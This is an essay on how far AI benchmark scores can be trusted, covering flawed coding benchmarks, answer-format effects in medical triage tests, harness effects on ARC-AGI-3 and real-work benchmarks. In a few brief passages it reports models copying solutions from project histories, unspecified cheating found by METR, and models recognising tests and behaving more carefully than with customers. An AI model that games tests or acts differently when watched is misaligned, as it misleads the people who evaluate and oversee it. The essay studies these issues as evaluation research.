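Keeping the questions secret is the obvious remedy. OpenAI recommends that experts write new problems privately, and calls this expensive but increasingly necessary. It keeps the answers off the web, but it solves only part of the problem:

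- To test a commercial model, somebody normally has to send the questions to the company's computers, and then trust the company not to train on them.
- A company can still publish the best score of many versions, as some did on Chatbot Arena.
- Developers can train on exercises that closely resemble the secret ones.
- Outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes.

### Correct answers that a test rejects

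The last of these matters because SWE-bench Verified contained many mistakes, even though OpenAI had created it in 2024 to remove the faulty problems from an earlier benchmark. Three engineers had reviewed each candidate problem. By early 2026 the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models' limits or to faults in the problems.

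OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned. For example, one set of tests fails any solution that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, a name a programmer would have no reason to choose. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the problem had not asked for. In one case, the official solution fixed three bugs, and the model was told about only one but failed unless it fixed all three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

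The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones that gave o3 trouble and were most likely to have faults. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, even a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

The two errors interact because contamination supplies the inside knowledge that some tests require. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. A model not trained on information about that version could have written a good fix and still failed. Near the top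 of the scale, differences in score could therefore reflect memory rather than skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised others to use SWE-Bench Pro, the newer test with both public and private projects. A company whose scores have stalled has an incentive to blame the test, but others have since reached similar conclusions. Epoch AI, a research institute, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

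The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, had the same flaws. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then screened the problems automatically and examined the 286 that looked suspicious. Its researchers, working with AI agents, judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable.

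The broken 30% of tasks can't all have been impossible, because a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them. Some were probably too easy to pass, since the engineers judged that the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark was inadequate tests, which accept incomplete fixes. Models may also have guessed or remembered the missing requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A benchmark can therefore be unfairly hard and unfairly easy at once, and a score of 80.3% doesn't show which fault had more effect.

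### A letter or an explanation

The form of the answer can change a score even when the questions are sound. The dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, was largely about this effect. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that the product underrated the urgency of 51.6% of the emergencies it tested.

The researchers took patient descriptions written by doctors and made 16 versions of each by varying details such as race and sex. They told the product to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor within weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department at once.

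The 51.6% is 33 of 64 answers, and all 64 concern two illnesses. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in five of 32. The researchers also tested stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general. Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, reported OpenAI's reply that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

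In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of objection in two studies. They had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they used other leading models. For the first study, they wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times in each format. The table gives the number of runs in which the model chose emergency care.

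| Model | One letter required | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently recognise the emergency, because it recommended emergency care every time it answered in its own words. Across 17 cases, the five models also did better with messages in a patient's style (70.1%) than with the exam-style prompt (63.6%). An earlier version of the paper concluded from these results that natural conversation rescues the models' performance.

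The second study didn't support that conclusion, as the latest version states. The study used 60 of the original descriptions and six models, and varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer separately. A doctor checked that the rewritten messages contained the same facts as the originals. The table's last column covers only the four descriptions of asthma and ketoacidosis that the original 51.6% was based on.

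| Wording | Answer | Answers in the accepted range | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Natural wording with free-text answers, which is closest to ordinary use, now gave the worst results, and requiring a letter gave the best. This was partly because of the grading. Two language models converted each free-text answer into a letter, with instructions to grade the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed. When asked about ketoacidosis without any test results, the tested models typically said to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The graders often recorded that as C, and all the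 free-text answers they counted as too low on these emergencies were Cs. When the same message required a letter, every tested model chose D for the ketoacidosis case.

Forcing a letter created failures in the first study and removed them in the second. These results are compatible because either the model or a grader has to reduce graded, conditional advice to one of four letters, and either can lose information in doing so. The first study also changed several things at once, including the instructions before the message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that because a model wrote a fresh answer in each format, they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders recorded it.

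Some of the disagreement is about medicine. The doctor who checked the grading thought C was a reasonable answer for an asthma patient who can still speak in full sentences. The original researchers consider the patient's raised carbon dioxide and weak breathing signs that the lungs may soon fail. But they kept D as the right answer in the version that left those measurements out.

Format doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors, though. It did worse than its competitors on the asthma case with the measurements. It chose C in 13 of 16 versions, while the six other models, given the same exam-style prompt, chose the emergency department in all 12 runs.

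Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, offer another explanation, which is that nobody had told the models how to weigh a missed emergency against a wasted trip. If a missed emergency is *k* times as costly as an unnecessary referral, a model should refer any patient whose probability *p* of needing emergency care satisfies

$$p>\frac{1}{1+k}$$

If a missed emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary referral (*k* = 5), the threshold for referral is about 17%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. Two models can therefore estimate the same probability of an emergency but give different advice because they use different thresholds. Yamin and colleagues asked several models for probabilities, and all of them ranked the cases well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. One was GPT-5-mini, which reportedly runs ChatGPT Health. When the researchers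 told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

This suggests that much of the failure came from a badly placed threshold, which is easier to correct than a lack of medical knowledge. But ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught at the same rate of false alarms. Yamin and colleagues couldn't investigate further because the version in the original study is no longer available.

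### The software around the model

A model only produces text. Software called a harness turns that text into game moves or computer commands, and determines how much of its earlier work the model can consult. On a single day in September 2026, the choice of harness changed one model's score by 37 points.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

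Memory mattered more here than extra thinking. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none". That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness with the setting at maximum. Similarly, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled the scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

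Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did too. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which was used for Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. The progress was real and very large, but the published gap exaggerated it.

Neither of Astra's scores is a mistake. The Standard figure is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same software. The adapter figure is a better guide for a customer who will use the model with those memory features switched on, for whom 62.7% is too low. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's view that even a score like 99.9% doesn't prove general intelligence, because closed puzzles with fixed rules lack the complexity of the real world.

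Models also sometimes recognise from the set-up that they are being tested and behave differently, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues note in their criticism of exam-style prompts. For example, a model might be more careful in a safety test than with customers, so the test would overstate its safety.

### What a single score can support

A single score shows only how well one version of a model did on one set of tasks, given the software, answer format and grader used. To claim more from a high score, testers need to rule out memorised answers, lenient grading, shortcuts and the kind of cheating METR found. They also need to check the questions and try other reasonable formats before concluding from a low score that a model lacks an ability. A tester who had seen only Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0 out of 25 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the model could recognise.

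Comparing two models on the same test removes only the errors that affect both equally. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on the asthma case by 25 to 0 when they answered with letters, but they tied when they answered in free text. One model's training data may also have included more of the questions than the other's. Many tests no longer separate the best models. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close to distinguish them reliably.

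Using several benchmarks helps more. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that people care whether a model can do mathematics, whatever it scores on one mathematics test, and that many imperfect tests can give a better estimate than one. How much better depends on whether the tests share their faults. Suppose each has a typical error of 6 points that is independent of the others and a typical error of 4 points that they all have in common. The typical error of an average over *n* tests is then

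$$\sqrt{4^2+\frac{6^2}{n}}$$

The error in the average is about 7.2 points with one test and about 4.5 with nine, but no number of tests brings it below 4. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both took their problems from the histories of real projects, and both had grading tests that required details the problems didn't state. Averaging their scores would not have removed much of that error.

A test may measure ability accurately but have little predictive validity, meaning that its scores do little to forecast later outcomes, such as whether a patient gets to hospital in time. In the ketoacidosis example, the right advice depended on a reading the patient hadn't yet taken, and a one-message test ends before the patient can report it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that the model can receive answers to its questions before anyone grades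 its advice. They call this the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work.

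## Does the argument from earlier failures go through?

People who doubt that test scores predict a language model's usefulness often point to the systems that came before it. Their argument makes four claims, the last of which is supposed to follow from the others:

1. Systems with high benchmark scores often failed in use.
2. They failed because of shortcut learning, dataset shift, weak human baselines, workflow misfit or proxy objectives.
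3. Language models meet the conditions that produce these five faults.
4. A language model's benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence of how useful it will be.

Earlier failures alone don't show that benchmark scores are uninformative. Even an accurate failure rate for high-scoring systems couldn't show this, because low-scoring systems might fail far more often. The direct evidence supports the weaker conclusion that scores are a fair guide to which of two models is better, at least when the models are far apart, but a poor guide to how much a particular use will gain.

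### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known people to argue along these lines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they say that benchmarks are useful for measuring progress in methods, but that people have often mistaken this for progress in applications. Their example is GPT-4's bar exam result. Narayanan points out in a set of slides that lawyers' job "isn't to answer bar exam questions all day." The two argue that the exam puts too much weight on knowledge of the law and too little on practical skills that are much harder to test in a standard format.

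Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Epic's sepsis model, but their claim is about how quickly institutions adopt AI, and the four-step argument goes further than they do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect very fast progress, quotes the passage at length. Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit another crime, to inform decisions about them. Most of this software relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, and they expect institutions to keep adopting AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. In another passage quoted in the reply, they accept that language models have made it fairly trivial to develop a translation application.

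Mondal and Bhardwaj come closer to making the whole argument. They conclude from their cases that benchmark success is often a weak proxy for the outcomes people want. But they would still use benchmarks to track what models can do, and they call a high score necessary but not sufficient evidence of usefulness. If a high score is necessary, a low score is enough to rule a system out, so scores must carry a good deal of information.

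The AI Futures Project rejects the comparison with older systems. A hospital that wanted a sepsis alarm had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the software to its records and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT only has to type in the treatment plan. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious hospitals, will set the pace of adoption.

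The forecasters are right that the technology has changed. Epic's original sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements to get a risk score. But the forecasters' figures measure adoption, and 76% of doctors could use a tool that helps few patients. Their remark that no good AI tools yet exist for predicting sepsis also seems too strong, given how much better version 2 of Epic's model did at four health systems.

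Some critics accept the doubts about benchmarks but reject what people conclude from them. *ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that benchmarks don't always measure real-world utility, but still argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. These views are compatible, because AI can become more capable even if benchmarks measure its usefulness poorly.

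### How often high-scoring systems failed

Nobody knows how often high-scoring systems failed. Mondal and Bhardwaj say that their 28 cases show a "systematic" gap between benchmarks and usefulness, but they don't explain how they found the cases. Their table's caption describes every system in it as one that scored well on a benchmark and failed at what mattered, so a system that scored well and worked could not have got in. (Even the size of the list varies. The abstract gives 28 cases, a later passage 25 and the caption 24, and the table has 28 entries.)

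The same list of 28 failures could come from very different failure rates. The rate would be 70% if companies had put 40 high-scoring systems into service, but 1% if they had put 2,800 into service.

Adding the published successes wouldn't fully solve this, because failures make better stories and so are more likely to be published. Suppose 1,000 high-scoring systems go into service, 200 fail, and researchers write up 10% of the failures and 1% of the successes. The literature then contains 20 failures and eight successes. A reader who counted them all would estimate a failure rate of 71%, when the true rate is 20%.

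The quality of the cases also varies. Some are well documented, such as the legal research tool from Westlaw that gave false information on a third of queries, or the six court opinions that ChatGPT invented and lawyers then relied on. Others are not failures of a deployed system at all:

- The entry on AI-written study summaries relies on learning experiments from 2006 and 2011, and says only that such summaries "plausibly" harm memory.
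- One entry is about tutoring software that helped students about as much as human tutors did. It is on the list because researchers seldom measured whether students could apply what they had learned elsewhere.
- The entry for Epic's sepsis model says that external validation showed "high or reasonable" performance, which contradicts both the paper's own text and the study it cites.

About half of the entries concern language models or other generative AI. These can be direct evidence about such models, but they can't also serve as earlier failures for predicting how language models will turn out.

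A better way to estimate a failure rate is to set the search rule before looking at the results. TechTarget reports on a review by researchers at Northwell Health, who searched three medical databases for outside tests of Epic's prediction tools and found 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients and 34 sites. The sepsis model, the one that became famous, had a mean AUROC of 0.65, lower than the 0.70 for a model of unplanned readmissions and the 0.79 for one that warns of patients getting worse. The sepsis figure is close to the 0.63 that Wong and colleagues found, so the model's weak performance was not unique to the University of Michigan's hospital.

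The review measured how well the tools ranked patients, not whether patients did better. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, an opinion article, criticizes journalists for focusing on the Michigan study and ignoring hospitals that had used the alarm to improve care. That criticism is fair, but hospitals with good results are more likely to announce them, so a handful of examples can't establish a success rate.

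A count of earlier systems should include some well-known successes. Speech recognition now writes captions and takes dictation on ordinary phones. Google said in 2016 that Google Translate had more than 500 million users and translated over 100 billion words a day. People found these products useful despite the disputes over human parity on Switchboard and in news translation. Mousa adds that machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Although these figures don't show that the machines decided well, they do show that systems of this kind were used outside the laboratory.

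Mammography has better evidence from the Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång at Lund University. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to Sweden's usual screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which newer software first scored the risk. The software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. With the software, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings.

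Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted cancers found between screenings, many of which are dangerous ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to conclude that the new routine was no worse, and it took much less work.

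A reviewer in 2015 would have listed computer-aided mammography as a failure, but one in 2026 would have to add that a different product later succeeded with a different procedure. The verdict on self-driving cars also depends on the date, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers needed more than two decades of gradually harder driving to improve them. A technology said to have failed in use often just hadn't worked yet when someone checked, and that difference matters a lot if the technology is improving quickly.

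### Whether the five faults caused the failures

The five faults cover every link between a score and a benefit, so almost any failure will fit at least one of them in hindsight. That fit is weak evidence of what caused the failure. A much better test is to change the suspected cause and see whether the failure changes too, as researchers did in some of the cases. BERT's accuracy on a set of arguments fell to chance when researchers removed cues such as the word "not", and the health-care algorithm selected far more Black patients when researchers trained it to predict illness instead of cost.

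In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test of the suspected shortcut in Epic's original sepsis model. They examined how much of the model's success came after doctors already suspected sepsis. For 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, they noted when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids or either of two blood tests. In about 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the official criteria. The researchers then scored the model three times, each time using fewer of its predictions.

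| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Two features of the comparison may exaggerate the fall. Early predictions use fewer measurements, which makes them harder for any model. The researchers also took each patient's highest score over the period, and patients without sepsis may have had more time to reach a high score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay for the others was about three and a half days. Even so, the result is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the model's use of antibiotics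 as an input.

The test also complicates the case of Epic's sepsis model, which people usually cite as an example of dataset shift. The mix of patients and the definition of sepsis mattered too. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that Epic also complained that the Michigan researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients. There are therefore at least four explanations for the failure. All are probably partly right, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. The explanations for Google Flu Trends' errors are also only suspicions.

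Other disappointments have more to do with cost, law or liability than with how well the model works. Netflix judged that its prize-winning blend wasn't worth the engineering effort. In radiology, Mousa describes rules that require developers to get an approved model approved again if they retrain it. That makes dataset shift harder to fix, since retraining on local scans is an obvious remedy. One insurer sells malpractice cover with a clause labelled "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital could also have good reason not to buy a radiology model that works perfectly, since most look for a single finding in one type of scan and a radiologist would need dozens of them to get through a day.

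In law, Kapoor himself blames other factors. Lawfare summarises a report he co-wrote on why AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. The three bottlenecks it lists are rules about who may practise law, the need for human oversight, and an arms race between opposing sides. Suppose two companies in a dispute each pay for 100 hours of legal drafting, and a language model makes drafting twice as fast. If each side responds by filing twice as many documents, both still pay for 100 hours, even if the model is accurate and the lawyers use it all day.

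None of the five faults describes that outcome very well. Workflow misfit is the closest, but the tool suits each lawyer's work, and the gain is lost to competition. The list is therefore incomplete. Cases like this are not evidence that the benchmark measured the wrong thing, and neither a better benchmark nor a better model could fix them.

### Whether language models meet the conditions

Language models meet the old conditions in some uses but not in others. The table gives a judgement for general models that the public uses directly, based on the evidence for each fault.

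| Fault | Condition behind it | Does the condition hold? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut learning | Test questions share cues with the training data | Partly: quirks of one dataset matter less, but cues common to many exams remain | High for inflated scores, low for harm in use |
| Dataset shift | Users' requests differ from the training data | For some users, such as speakers of languages with little text online | Fairly high |
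| Weak human baseline | Testers use too few, hurried or unsuitable people | Often, since it depends on the testers and not on the model | High |
| Workflow misfit | Other people must check, approve or act on the output | Seldom for private use, often inside organisations | Moderate |
| Proxy objective | Developers reward something easier to measure than benefit | Yes, and with stronger optimisation than before | High that it holds, low on how much harm it does |

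Counting how many of the five conditions hold is a poor way to estimate how likely language models are to disappoint, because the conditions have different consequences. Of the two that most clearly hold, a weak baseline only makes comparisons with people unreliable, while a proxy objective can make the model itself worse.

The judgements in the table also don't apply to a general model that an organisation has tuned for one narrow job, where most of the old conditions return.

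### Whether scores predict usefulness

Suppose hospitals try 100 tools with high scores and 100 with low scores, and 40 of the high-scoring tools fail, compared with 90 of the low-scoring ones. A hospital that picks a high-scoring tool has a 60% chance of success instead of 10%, so the score is very useful even though high-scoring tools often fail. Lists of failures leave out the low-scoring tools, so they can't be used to measure how well scores predict success.

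The easiest check is to compare benchmark scores with people's ratings of the answers. In 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues did this for four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, using 160 benchmarks and ratings from more than 2,000 people. Scores on most of the benchmarks agreed closely with the ratings. But models with better scores did worse on a few kinds of rating, including one for safety.

Four models from one family are weak evidence. If people prefer larger models, any test on which larger models do better will rank the four in the same order as the ratings do. The study is little help to a buyer, who usually has to choose between rival models of similar strength. Kearns found that size is a problem for this kind of research in general. When researchers use standard statistical methods to extract an underlying ability from many test scores, they often get little more than a measure of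 the model's size. His own method accounts for size separately, and the abilities it extracts were better at predicting scores on tests he had left out. But those are still test scores, which may be no guide to whether anyone's work improved.

Experiments in which people do work tasks come closer to measuring usefulness. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or none. They did tasks such as revising a financial report, analysing a statistical test or making slides, which took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work and another $15 if it was good. Experienced people in the same field graded the results out of seven.

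Each year of model progress was associated with an 8% cut in the time people took to finish a task, and each tenfold increase in training compute with a 6.3% cut. Merali describes the yearly gain as "several minutes" a task, but 8% of the 25 minutes that people took without AI is only two minutes. The analysis also assigns the group without AI a model release date of November 2022, so part of the trend may come from having a model at all rather than a newer one.

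Newer models produced higher-quality work on their own, but people using them did not produce better work than people using older models. Merali attributes this to people stopping once the work seems good enough. The bonus may have encouraged this, because it paid nothing extra for raising a grade from five to seven. But the average grade with AI was only 3.9, so most people could still have earned more by doing better work. Someone who had tested only the models would have wrongly predicted that the quality of people's work would improve.

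The benefit also depended heavily on the kind of task. On analysis and writing tasks, having a model raised earnings by $1.58 a minute. On tasks with several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.34, which could have been due to chance. People could only use the models through a plain chat window with few tools, so the $0.34 figure probably understates what current products can do. The gains in pay per minute also call for some caution, because a few people who finish very quickly can raise the average a lot.

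An earlier experiment by Merali (2024), also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, did find that the quality of work improved. It gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks and the same choice of 13 models or none. For every tenfold increase in computing power, they worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained the most. The same increase in computing power therefore saved translators about twice as much time as it saved the consultants, analysts and managers, and only the translators' work improved in quality.

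Neither experiment compared people's results with the models' benchmark scores. But scores generally rise with computing power and release date, so both experiments are indirect evidence that people get more done with models that score higher. This counts against the claim that scores are uninformative. The benefit varied so much from job to job, though, that the experiments don't support the claim that scores predict its size.

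The two claims are easy to confuse, because a test can rank models perfectly with almost any size of benefit. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on a test. In one office they save 4%, 5% and 6% of the staff's time, and in another they save 10%, 30% and 50%. The test ranks the models perfectly in both offices. Replacing the middle model with the best one saves one more percentage point of staff time in the first office and 20 more in the second, a difference that can't be predicted from the scores alone.

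### Two tests built from real jobs

One response is to build benchmarks from work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, takes tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals based each task on something they had produced at work, such as a legal brief or a nursing plan. Other professionals then compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch was Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, a competitor, which is some reassurance that the grading was not biased toward OpenAI's own models. It matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time.

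A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system met that standard on six projects, or 2.5%.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use real paid work, expert judges and models from the same few months, but their results are far apart. One reason is that the Remote Labor Index's projects are longer, taking a professional about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven for a GDPval task. The projects also include much more video, sound, architecture and 3D design, which language models were bad at, while GDPval has more documents and spreadsheets. GDPval also supplies a clear brief with the files needed, so someone has already decided what to ask for.

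The gap did not close as models improved. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.2. Around the same time, Claude Opus 4.5 completed nine projects on the Remote Labor Index, or 3.75%. OpenAI later reported 83% on GDPval for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Much stronger models have come out since then, so none of these figures is a good estimate of what models can do now.

Scores near zero are also a poor basis for ranking models. At launch, xAI's Grok 4 did better than GPT-5 on the Remote Labor Index, 2.1% to 1.7%, while GPT-5 did much better than Grok 4 on GDPval. But on the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects, those scores amount to five acceptable projects for Grok 4 and four for GPT-5, a difference too small to show a serious disagreement between the benchmarks.

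Even with a realistic test, a buyer needs another number to work out the benefit. Let *w* be the share of the model's outputs that are good enough to use, *H* the hours a person needs to do the job, and *R* the hours needed to check the model's version. If the person starts again from scratch whenever the output isn't good enough, the average time saved is

$$wH-R$$

With GPT-5.2's 70.9% on a seven-hour task and one hour of checking, the saving is about four hours. With Claude Opus 4.5's 3.75% on a 29-hour project and one hour of checking, it is about five minutes. If checking the project takes two hours, using the model loses almost an hour. Neither test measures checking time, which will be quite different for verifying a spreadsheet's totals and looking for omissions in a contract.
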